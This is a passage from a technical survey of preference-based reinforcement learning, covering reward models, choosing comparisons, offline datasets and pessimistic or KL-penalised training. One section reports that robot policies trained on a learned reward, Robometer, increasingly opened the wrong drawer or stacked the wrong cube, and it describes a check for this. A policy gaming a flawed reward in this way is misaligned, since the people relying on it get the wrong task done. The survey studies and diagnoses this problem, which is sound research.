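| Two-legged runner, medium quality | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Two-legged runner, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| One-legged hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

For the runner, an uninformative reward worked about as well as the true one. The random hopper recordings differ because episodes end when the hopper falls, so a positive constant reward encourages staying upright, while a zero reward does not. The maze and traffic tasks did require a reward that reflected the goal.

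Shin and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to imitation. When every reward is zero, the algorithm behind these figures copies the recorded actions, which works well if the recordings are good. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many benchmarks even the true reward with its sign reversed could produce good, safe policies. Li attributes this to pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour, which gives the agent a reason to stay close to the recordings in the long run. If nearly all the recorded behaviour is competent, an agent that stays close to it has few ways to perform badly.

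A policy's score is weak evidence about its reward model on tasks where training with no reward information works almost as well as training with perfect information. For the medium-quality runner, the difference is 198 points out of 4,096, so a reward model that does at least as well as no reward information can raise the score only slightly. In the maze, the difference is about 100 points out of 135, so scores there are more informative. Anyone comparing reward models offline should also train a zero-reward policy and report how much of that difference each model recovers.

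Zhou and Biyik also trained zero-reward policies, which performed worse than policies trained on the true reward in most of their tasks, so the reward usually mattered somewhat. Their result suggests that once a reward model is good enough for these datasets, fitting the preference answers better improves the policy little. The fit could still matter for an online policy, which can try behavior that the recordings don't contain.

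Tasks whose goal is absent from the recordings make a better test. Shin and colleagues recorded random movements of a cart with a pole attached, then used preferences to teach it to spin the pole anticlockwise while staying in view. The cart did this in an average of 72 of every 200 steps in the recordings, while the trained policy did it in 190, which it couldn't have achieved by copying the data.

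### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A failure can grow unnoticed even when the reward model is accurate and the policy's success rate is rising. In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The reward came from Robometer, the robot reward model described earlier, which learned partly from comparisons and partly from labels of task progress.

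Robometer appeared to score the starting policy's attempts well, ranking a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Training with Robometer's scores as the reward then raised the success rate from 17% to 27%. But the share of attempts in which the arm opened the wrong (upper) drawer and failed the task also rose, from 14% to 25%. When Luo and colleagues instead used the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by less than 2 points.

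The 85% is an average over two different kinds of failure. About a sixth of the failures were wrong-drawer attempts, and the reward model scored successes above these only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It scored successes above the rest, which were mostly attempts that achieved little, about 91% of the time. Because these easier comparisons were much more common, they largely determined the average.

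The KL formula explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the policy's overall average. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while all attempts together averaged 0.32. Training therefore moved the policy away from attempts that opened no drawer and towards both kinds of drawer opening, even though Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly lower than successes on average.

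The problem also occurred on a real robot arm. In 120 trials, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the starting policy and 10% for policies trained on task completion. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, which rates attempts from 1 to 5, produced the same pattern in simulation.

Luo and colleagues also tested the cause directly. After each simulated attempt, they put the objects that the instruction hadn't named back where they started, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction hadn't named, now looked like no progress. Training on these scores raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only about 2.

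### What to measure on the policy's own behaviour

A better test uses samples from the policy about to be trained, on the prompts or tasks it will train on. A developer can label some pairs of these samples to check whether the reward model ranks them correctly, and can measure the spread of its scores without any labels. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, a simple average of accuracy and reward variance had a correlation of 0.94 with the true gain after one pass, higher than either measure alone, though this figure also comes from six reward models.

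Shang and colleagues tried a version of accuracy that ignores a misranked pair when the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since such errors are usually harmless. Ten sampled responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average. This measure usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to responses that the policy was unlikely to produce did not consistently help.

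Examining each kind of failure separately has worked better so far, though only on two robot tasks. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy, sort its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and compare the groups' average scores. They expect wrong-object failures to become more common if they score higher than the attempts they would replace. In the drawer task, the comparison is with all attempts. In the second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block with another cube nearby. The starting policy chose between the cubes by position, so a wrong stack mainly replaced a correct one.

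In one arrangement of the cubes, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would favor wrong stacks, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, correct stacks scored higher on average, and the share of wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Comparing the average scores gave the right prediction in all nine such studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. Each check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

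However, the check can find the wrong-drawer error only if someone has thought to make it a category, and it covers only what the starting policy already does. Training can create new behaviour, including behaviour that the reward model badly overrates. Catching that requires collecting and labelling new samples from the policy as it changes.

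## Choosing comparisons that help the current policy

An online method needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show people. The usual rule relies on an ensemble of reward models, typically three that differ only in their random starting parameters. Each model predicts which option people would prefer in each of a large batch of random pairs from past behaviour, and people then compare the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

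Suppose three models predict that a person will prefer segment A to segment B with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For another pair, they predict 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. Any answer about the first pair contradicts at least one model, while an answer about the second does little to show which model is right.

Choosing pairs by disagreement often barely beats choosing them at random. While developing OPRIDE, a 2026 method for fixed datasets, Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches with ten labels on each of seven simulated robot-arm tasks. The policies scored 58 on average with random pairs and 57 with pairs chosen by disagreement.

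Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Reward models can disagree strongly about behaviour that the current policy hardly ever produces, such as clumsy movements from early in training. A label then improves the reward model in a region that contributes almost nothing to the policy's return. They call this query-policy misalignment: the chosen segments lie outside the current policy's visitation distribution. (STAIR, a method from 2025, addresses "stage misalignment", which means comparing segments from different phases of a task and is a separate problem.)

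### Eight questions about a route

In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, a point moves across a square from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10). Each step can change each coordinate by up to 1, so the best route takes nine diagonal steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A program used this reward to compare eight pairs of five-step segments in total, one pair at a time.

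The researchers ran PEBBLE, the replay-based method described earlier, with pairs chosen at random, by disagreement, or from the policy's most recent behaviour. The first pair was random in every case. When they plotted the next few pairs, the segments chosen at random or by disagreement were mostly away from the places the policy was then visiting. Recent segments showed small variations on its current route, and the policy learned much faster from them.

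The reward model fitted to recent segments penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did. This made it inaccurate but more useful for finding the straight route. A test of its accuracy over the whole square could easily have missed this advantage.

The same problem appeared in simulated walking and running. The segments PEBBLE chose had a low likelihood under the current policy, meaning the policy would rarely have taken those actions in those states. Restricting the questions to recent behaviour raised the likelihood and the policy's score, with no other change to the method.

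### Labels and value updates from recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues' full method, QPA, usually draws its pairs at random from the ten most recent trajectories, though it used the latest 30 or 60 for the robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE's pool held 100 trajectories. QPA needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement between reward models.

QPA also changes how the critic learns. Each update uses a batch of 1,024 recorded steps, half from the same recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. The critic therefore trains more on the region where the reward model has the newest labels. Once labelling ends, QPA again draws every batch from the whole buffer.

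A simple bound motivates both changes. Let ε_r be the reward model's average absolute error over the states and actions the current policy visits, and ε_Q the critic's average error there in predicting the learned return. Then the critic's average error about the true return satisfies

$$\text{value error}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_Q.$$

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can produce a value error of 1. Reward errors for behaviour outside the policy's visitation distribution don't appear in the formula. The proof assumes this distribution stays the same from step to step, which fits a policy's long-run behaviour better than an episode with a fixed start. The bound covers only what the policy already does, so a policy could satisfy it perfectly even if a better action remains undiscovered.

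Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each and scripted labels. They reported returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the arm tasks.

| Task | Labels | True reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 832 | 234 | 400 | 468 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
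| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

On the locomotion tasks, QPA closed about half of the average gap between PEBBLE and training on the true reward. The evidence from the arm tasks is much weaker. The success rate for opening the drawer had a standard deviation of more than 40 points between runs, so QPA's 7-point lead could easily be chance. Still, QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and label count that Hu and colleagues listed.

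Part of that lead may come from cropping, since QPA makes 20 shorter pairs from each labelled one and PEBBLE makes none. In tests that added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time, asking about recent behaviour helped on its own, drawing half of each batch from recent data usually helped further, and cropping helped on most but not all tasks.

Choosing better questions also doesn't remove the need to ask enough of them. With 5,000 labels instead of 10,000, the humanoid scored only 79 under QPA, though PEBBLE and SURF did even worse.

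In a small test on the cheetah task with 100 labels from two people, QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The human labels also led to more natural running than the scripted labels, which counted only forward speed and so could favour a cheetah sliding on its back over one standing still.

### When local labels trap the policy

Hu and colleagues also tried taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer, in case it contained valuable behaviour that the latest trajectories lacked, but performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They argue that random sampling from the buffer finds high-reward segments only by luck, and that the other questions are wasted. But an improving agent's buffer consists largely of its older, worse attempts. The experiment therefore shows that asking about past behaviour hurts performance, but provides little evidence about the effect of asking about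 behaviour better than the current policy's.

The regret decomposition from earlier shows why behaviour better than the current policy's needs labels too. Labels on recent behaviour reduce how much the reward model overrates the policy being trained. They do much less to reduce how much it underrates the best policy if that policy does things the current one never does.

Suppose a robot arm must open a drawer whose catch releases only after the arm pushes the drawer inwards. The current policy tugs at the handle, and people compare its tugs. The reward model learns to score firm tugs highly and may score a push badly, since a push moves the drawer the wrong way. Training then makes pushes even rarer, so people never see them and cannot correct the score by labelling more tugs.

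Local labels are enough when the policy can improve in small steps. For example, if a running robot occasionally takes a slightly longer stride and people prefer it, the policy shifts towards longer strides, and the next round of labels covers strides that are slightly longer still. The policy therefore has to keep varying its actions. QPA's reinforcement learning algorithm produces this variation by rewarding some randomness, which Hu and colleagues found was important to the policy's performance. People also have to keep labelling as the policy changes. On some of the quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent given the true reward, but its progress stalled after labelling stopped.

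The size of the pool also matters. If the policy opens the drawer in 2% of attempts, its latest ten attempts have an 18% chance of including a success, and the latest hundred have an 87% chance. A small pool can also contain pairs so alike that comparing them gives little information. In Hu and colleagues' tests, five trajectories were not always better than ten, and fifty gave no improvement on quadruped running. Recency is only a rough guide to relevance. A 2026 follow-up, *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, selects queries by how likely they are under the current policy rather than by recency.

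### Extending the labels just beyond the policy

A policy update usually changes the policy's behaviour only slightly, so reward model errors just outside the labelled region can misdirect it immediately. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models reliably judged trajectories like those in their labelled data but did poorly on unfamiliar ones that the policy reached by exploring.

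The PPE method alternates between collecting behaviour and choosing questions. During collection, it encourages the agent to explore regions near the current policy where existing data are sparse. It then chooses questions from a mix of unfamiliar trajectories and ones similar to those already labelled. The labels train the reward model, which supplies the rewards for the next policy update.

If a gripper reaches the handle and stops, nearby unfamiliar behaviour might include a slight pull. Comparing stopping with pulling puts the new behaviour on the same scale as the old one. The old behaviour stays in the comparisons because the reward model still has to score it correctly while the policy changes.

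In continuous control tasks, PPE used labels and environment steps more efficiently than the methods Zhu and colleagues compared it with. This is compatible with QPA doing worse with older questions, because PPE's additional segments come from the edge of the current policy rather than from anywhere in its history. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already reported, in *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that questions near the policy worked better when they were deliberately varied. Neither result guarantees that a policy will escape a trap when the solution is far from its current behavior. If the arm has to push, wait and then pull, trying slightly different tugs may never produce the whole sequence.

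Two other methods from 2025 widen the search in different ways. *SENIOR* (2025) adds an exploration bonus based on the ratio

$$g(s)=\frac{\text{density of state }s\text{ in the preference data}}{\text{density of state }s\text{ in the agent's experience}}.$$

A state with density 0.10 in the preference data and 0.02 in the agent's experience has a ratio of 5. If the agent visits it ten times as often, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the incentive to return weakens, so the bonus fades as training goes on. The bonus could help the agent repeat a rare successful pull once people have favoured it, but it can't lead the agent to a state that has never appeared in a comparison.

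*PB$^2$* (2025) trains several policies at once. One maximises the learned reward, and a classifier trained on the states that the policies visit helps keep the others different from it. The pairs for comparison come from all the policies' recent trajectories, so each comparison concerns behaviour that some current policy produces, but together they cover a wider range of behaviour than one policy could. Training the extra policies takes more computation and more steps in the environment.

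A similar difficulty arises when a language model rarely gives the one correct answer to a question. Comparing two of its usual wrong answers reveals little about the correct one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that the data requirements of existing online methods grow exponentially with the scale of the reward, even when those methods explore actively. Their alternative avoids this growth by exploring according to preferences.

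### Choosing questions for a fixed dataset

An offline learner can't collect better trajectories by running its improved policy, but it can still choose which trajectories people compare. The most useful comparisons help decide between policies that might be the best. Differences between plausible reward functions don't matter if they all lead to the same policy.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first analyse questions about the recorded trajectories themselves. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the regret by

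$$\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where N_o is the number of recorded steps and N_p the number of comparisons. C_T and C_R measure how well the recordings cover the best policy for learning the dynamics and the reward, and κ is the factor for the flat ends of the preference curve. A hundred times as many comparisons shrink the second term tenfold but leave the first unchanged. With random questions, α is 1. With questions chosen by reward uncertainty it is at most 1, so the theorem promises that this choice will do no worse than random but not that it will do better.

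Their own method, Sim-OPRL, asks people about simulated trajectories:

1. It learns a model of the environment from the recordings, along with an estimate of where that model is unreliable.
2. It finds policies that could be the best under some reward consistent with the answers so far.
3. It runs such policies in the learned environment and asks a person to compare the resulting trajectories.
4. It refits the reward model and repeats, then trains the final policy with pessimism about both the reward and the environment.

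If one recording shows the arm reaching the handle and another shows it pulling, a simulation can join them into a complete attempt that nobody recorded. LEASE also simulated segments, but its reward models labelled them. In this method, a person labels them. Pace and colleagues have intensive care in mind, where testing a treatment policy could kill a patient but a clinician can compare two simulated courses of treatment. In their experiments, the method needed fewer comparisons than asking about recorded trajectories did. The method still depends on the simulator, which might show a recovery that the treatment would never produce, so it avoids regions where the learned dynamics are uncertain.

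OPRIDE asks only about recorded segments, so a person never has to judge an imaginary one. After every answer, it fits several reward models and trains a value function for each. For two value functions i and j, it looks for the pair of trajectories with the largest

$$\Big|\big[V_i(\tau_1)-V_i(\tau_2)\big]-\big[V_j(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_2)\big]\Big|.$$

Suppose one function gives trajectories A and B values of 10 and 4, and the other gives them 5 and 9. A is ahead by 6 under the first function and B is ahead by 4 under the second, so the expression equals 10 and the pair is a good one to ask about. Now suppose the first function gives C and D values of 20 and 14, and the second gives them 12 and 6. The functions differ by 8 on each trajectory, but C is ahead by 6 under both, so the expression is zero.

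A method based on reward disagreement can also compare gaps, but values include the reward the agent could earn afterwards. Two reward models may disagree about how bad it is to drop an object and still lead to the same policy, which never drops it. Their value functions will then be close, so OPRIDE will choose other comparisons.

In the seven-task comparison at the start of this section, OPRIDE's questions gave an average score of 83, compared with 58 for random pairs and 57 for disagreement. Policy training was the same in all three cases, so the gain came from the choice of pairs. Across a main set of ten arm tasks, again with ten labels each, OPRIDE's scores average 67 (the printed average, 65.3, doesn't match them). An older disagreement-based method averaged 30, and the closest competitor, which also chooses questions to learn about the best policy, averaged 57.

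Some of these tasks are better evidence than others. On one pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1, but the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 when every reward was zero. The disagreement-based method scored 10.6, so using its ten labels was worse than using no reward information. On a sweeping task, OPRIDE scored 78.5 against 29.0 for zero reward, which is a much clearer success. The recordings also contained good behaviour, since about 5% of the data came from a slightly perturbed scripted policy. Ten questions can help to find such behaviour only if it was recorded.

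Expert demonstrations offer another way to narrow the candidates. In September 2025, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi introduced BRIDGE in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The method learns to imitate the expert from a fixed set of demonstrations, then keeps every policy whose predicted trajectories are close enough to those of the imitation policy. It repeatedly picks two policies from this set that differ in ways earlier comparisons have not settled, runs both to produce new trajectories, and asks a person which trajectory is better.

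The permitted distance shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n demonstrations, so four times as many halve it. Over T rounds of comparison, the total shortfall of the chosen policies from the best one grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{T\log\!\left(1+\frac Tn\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Here γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits a state and action. The second term is large if the expert rarely reaches some part of the task, because few demonstrations then show what to do there. In both discrete and continuous control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or online preference learning alone.

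The guarantee is very loose. For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, at 95% confidence, the permitted distance exceeds the largest possible distance even with 100,000 demonstrations, so it excludes no policies. A practical set has to be much smaller than the theorem's. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy. If every demonstration shows a competent person opening the drawer by a slow route, more demonstrations will shrink the set around that route, and a faster route may never appear in a comparison.

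## Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

A developer who cannot collect more labels can still change how policy training uses the reward model. Ordinary training treats every fitted score as correct, whether it rests on fifty comparisons or one. Cautious methods discourage behaviour whose scores have little evidence behind them. Some lower the reward estimate where it is uncertain, and others penalise the policy for straying from the behaviour in the data.

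### Planning for the least favourable reward

Pessimism judges a policy by the least favourable reward that is still consistent with the comparisons. FREEHAND, the method that Zhan and colleagues analyse, does this in three steps:

1. It fits a reward by maximum likelihood, as usual.
2. It keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the best one. Call this set 𝓡.
3. It chooses the policy π with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference policy μ, usually the one behind the recordings:

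$$W(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)\big],$$

where J_r is the expected return under reward r.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 2, every ordinary response has a reward of exactly 0.5, and one rare response has won both of its comparisons with ordinary ones. The maximum likelihood estimate of the rare response's reward is 2. Lowering that estimate to 0 reduces the log-likelihood by about 1.5, so with a margin of 2, a reward of 0 stays in the set. The cautious policy therefore avoids the response, because 0 is less than 0.5. If the response had won 16 of 20 comparisons, its lowest reward in the set would be about 0.86, and the policy would use it.

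The third step subtracts the reference policy's return because comparisons determine only differences in return. Suppose the reference policy hovers beside a drawer handle, few comparisons include a pull, and two reward functions fit the answers about equally well. The first gives hovering a return of 1 and pulling 3, while the second gives hovering 5 and pulling 4. Without the subtraction, the worst-case return is 1 for hovering and 3 for pulling, so the method would choose pulling.

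Lowering both returns under the second reward by 4 changes none of the predicted answers, but the worst cases become 1 for hovering and 0 for pulling. The method would then choose hovering, so its choice depends on an arbitrary constant. With the subtraction, hovering has a worst-case advantage of 0 and pulling has −1, whatever the constant, so the policy keeps hovering.

Pessimism also removes the most dangerous part of the regret, the overrating of the trained policy. If the true reward is in the set, the minimum in W(π) can't exceed the policy's true advantage J(π) − J(μ). The trained policy π̂ maximises W, so W(π̂) is at least W(π*). Together these give

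$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\mu)\big]-W(\pi^*).$$

The right side doesn't contain π̂. It is small whenever the comparisons cover the best policy, so the data no longer have to cover every policy that training might produce. The same argument works for any other target policy. If the target is the reference, the right side is zero, so the trained policy does at least as well as the reference.

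These guarantees hold with high probability, and only if the candidates include the true reward. A reward model that scores an answer as its length times a single weight would still fail when medium-length answers are best. The theory also leaves a constant in ζ unspecified, so someone has to choose the margin.

The main obstacle is computation. Step 3 searches over all policies and, for each one, over every reward that passes the likelihood test. If the learner must also estimate the environment's dynamics, the search also covers all plausible dynamics. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this search is hard in general and suggest replacing the test with a penalty on rewards that fit the data poorly.

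When the comparisons are between single actions, the policy takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state, without pessimism. The guarantee also requires that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

### Pessimism inside the critic

A standard identity in reinforcement learning makes the worst case easier to compute. Under any reward, a policy's advantage over the policy μ that made the recordings is

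$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[Q_h(s_h,\pi)-Q_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Q_h(s_h, a_h) is the value of the recorded action under policy π and reward r, and Q_h(s_h, π) is the average value of the actions π would take in the same state. Both are evaluated at recorded states, so nobody has to run the new policy. Suppose the recorded arm pulls the handle, while the current policy pulls or lets go with equal probability. If the critic values pulling at 4 and letting go at 6, the policy's actions average 5, an advantage of 1 over the recorded action at this step. A pessimistic critic lowers the value of letting go as far as it can while staying consistent with the recordings and labels.

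Ren and Xie build their method, OPAC, on this idea. In each round, it chooses a critic and a reward together to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the policy's estimated advantage over the recordings
- the critic's inconsistency, meaning how far its values are from the reward plus the value of the next state
- the reward's error in predicting the labels, which for comparisons is a logistic loss

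The algorithm then multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its value and rescales the probabilities to sum to one before the next round. Stopping after K rounds adds regret that shrinks as H²/√K, so the full guarantee needs about as many rounds as there are trajectories.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) describes a similar contest as a game in which the policy raises its advantage and the critic lowers it. The paper's method, APPO, fits the reward model once and then keeps it fixed. The critic's values already imply rewards, so it doesn't need a second reward model. If the critic assigns 4.4 to the current step and 4 to the next state, then with γ = 0.9 the implied reward is 4.4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.8. For pairs of recorded trajectories, APPO adds up the implied rewards along each one and penalises the critic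 when the difference between the two totals doesn't match the difference under the fitted reward model.

APPO's guarantee needs about as many comparisons as FREEHAND's but far more unlabelled trajectories, because their number grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε² for a regret of ε. The theorem also requires the penalty weight to exceed the per-trajectory coverage coefficient, which was about 10¹⁵ in the 50-step coin-flipping example. In the experiments, Kang and Oh set the weight by hand to the equivalent of about 33, so their results don't test the theorem directly.

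They used eight simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted labels and chose recordings from which a policy can't learn with random or constant rewards. The plain two-stage method in the comparison used the same reward model. Success rates with 500 labels, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | True reward | Plain two-stage | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 88% | 10% | 54% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 56% | 0% | 64% |
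| Turn a dial | 75% | 61% | 81% |
| Close a box | 93% | 29% | 18% |
| Sweep | 98% | 87% | 27% |
| Sweep into a target | 79% | 28% | 24% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Pull a lever | 98% | 79% | 76% |

With 500 labels, APPO averaged 54% and the plain method 49%, though the plain method did better on five of the eight tasks. APPO's lead comes mostly from the two button tasks. With 1,000 labels, the averages were 56% and 51%. Both methods used the same reward model, so the large differences in both directions must come from policy training. They can't be attributed to pessimism alone, because the two policy algorithms also differ in other ways. The difference in algorithms also helps explain how APPO could beat the policy trained on the true reward, since that policy used the plain method's algorithm.

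### What a KL penalty gains

The KL penalty used with language models leaves the fitted reward unchanged and discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty can also reduce the number of labels needed.

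They measure regret on the penalised objective, so both the trained policy and the best one are penalised for their distance from the reference. Once the permitted regret ε is small compared with β, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/(βε), rather than the 1/ε² of earlier analyses. Cutting the permitted regret tenfold therefore takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times as many. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate.

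The penalised policy needs fewer labels because it responds smoothly to reward errors. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference gives each half the time, and β is 1. A reward model that scores one of them 0.2 too high moves its probability to 55%, which lowers the penalised objective by 0.005. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts this loss to about 0.00125, a quarter as much. Reward errors shrink as 1/√n with n labels, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. Without a penalty, the policy would switch completely to whichever response scored higher, and the loss could be as large as the error.

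To reach this rate, Zhao and colleagues collect labels in two rounds. People first compare responses from the reference policy. An intermediate policy trained on those labels then produces the responses for the second round, and the final reward model learns from both sets. The first round must be large enough to bring the reward error below about β on every response. The intermediate policy then covers the best penalised policy well, so the coverage coefficient affects only the size of the first round. In a synthetic test with five actions, splitting the labels equally between the rounds gave much lower regret than using them all on responses from the reference policy.

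Under this result, a small regret doesn't imply a high true reward when β is large, because the best penalised policy then stays near the reference. The first round also needs a reference policy that covers every response. The earlier example, in which the reward model overrated one response in a hundred by 2, violates the condition for any β below about 2.

### Why KL can be too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than the KL penalty on responses the reference policy rarely produces. For each response, the KL penalty is β ln(π/π_ref) and the chi-squared penalty is β(π/π_ref). If a policy makes a response 100 times as common as it is under the reference policy, the penalty is 4.6β under KL and 100β under chi-squared.

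The faster growth matches the way reward errors spread. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the average of π/π_ref over the trained policy's responses. The average error on the trained policy's responses is then at most e√C. The chi-squared penalty is βC, so what remains of any overrating after the penalty is at most

$$e\sqrt C-\beta C\;\le\;\frac{e^2}{4\beta},$$

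however far the policy moves. The penalty therefore acts as a form of pessimism, with no need to search through a set of rewards. Huang and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that only the target policy needs coverage.

In the example of the overrated response, e is 0.2. A policy that always gives the worthless response has C = 100, so the error bound is 0.2 × √100 = 2, which is the amount by which the reward model overrates that response. With β = 0.25, the KL penalty on that policy is only 1.15, while the chi-squared penalty is 25.

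Weaker KL regularisation also can't favour good responses without favouring the worthless one even more. If the KL formula raises the probability of a response worth 1 by a factor of k relative to one worth 0.5, it raises the probability of the worthless response, which scores 2, by a factor of k² relative to the response worth 1. Under the chi-squared penalty, probabilities rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially. At the best β for each penalty, the policy's true reward is 0.62 with KL and 0.86 with chi-squared.

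Huang and colleagues give another example, in which the labels may contain no evidence about the reward model's error. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5. There are also two rare responses, each with a probability of 0.5% when there are 100 comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. All other responses are worth 0. In about 13% of datasets, neither rare response appears in any pair, and the fitted reward may favour the wrong one. When that happens, a policy trained with the KL penalty at its best β gives the safe response only 83% of the time and earns 0.08 less than always giving it. With the chi-squared penalty, the policy gives the safe response 98% of the time and earns 0.01 less. In a more elaborate construction, KL fails at every β.

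The experiments used χPO, which combines both penalties. It changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the KL formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. With β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With β = 0.005, χPO still won 51.6% after four passes, while DPO won 0.5%.

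Part of that gap arises because the same β gives χPO a stronger total penalty. The best results were almost equal, so the experiment supports chi-squared mainly as protection against a badly chosen β or too much training. Developers still have to choose β, and in theory the best value depends on how well the data cover the target policy, which they usually don't know.

### When no single reward explains the preferences

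All these guarantees assume that one reward explains people's answers. When preferences form a cycle, as in the population that prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, a common goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering such a policy is not enough to find one. They construct two populations and one data policy that covers an unbeaten policy in each, with a coefficient of at most 2. For any method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of these populations some rival beats the method's policy about 53% of the time or more, on average.

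In a small example, the data compare only responses A and B, and people are equally likely to prefer either. In one population, people always prefer a third response, C, to A, but prefer B to C 75% of the time, so neither A nor C beats B. In the other population, A and B swap roles, so A is the unbeaten response. The data look the same in both populations. The safest policy is to give each response a third of the time, but even then some rival wins 58% of comparisons against it.

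With a single reward, the learner only has to match a target that the data cover, whether or not C exists, but without a single reward it has to know how its policy compares with rivals, including those missing from the data. Huang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an iterative version of χPO. The guarantee requires the data to cover a strong rival to every policy.

### Simpler constraints in robot control

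Some methods for robot control enforce caution by restricting the policy directly. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025) fit a reward model as usual, then limit reinforcement learning to actions that the dataset supports. They argue that unsupported actions let the policy exploit reward errors and cause much of the difficulty in training it. They report high learning efficiency on several robot-control datasets. However, restricting single actions can't stop a policy from combining recorded steps into a bad sequence.

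DTR, Tu and colleagues' method, addresses that problem by imitating high-return recordings before it relies on the critic. In their six-state example, the only complete recorded routes from state 1 are 1–3–5 and 1–4–6. Even with the faulty reward, imitating the route with the higher predicted return leads to the correct choice, 1–3–5.

STAR, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, adds caution to both stages. The ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between two segments grows, so a reward model can become extremely confident about a pair that someone compared once. STAR replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε and the label 0 with ε. For a single labelled pair, the loss is then lowest at a gap of

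$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

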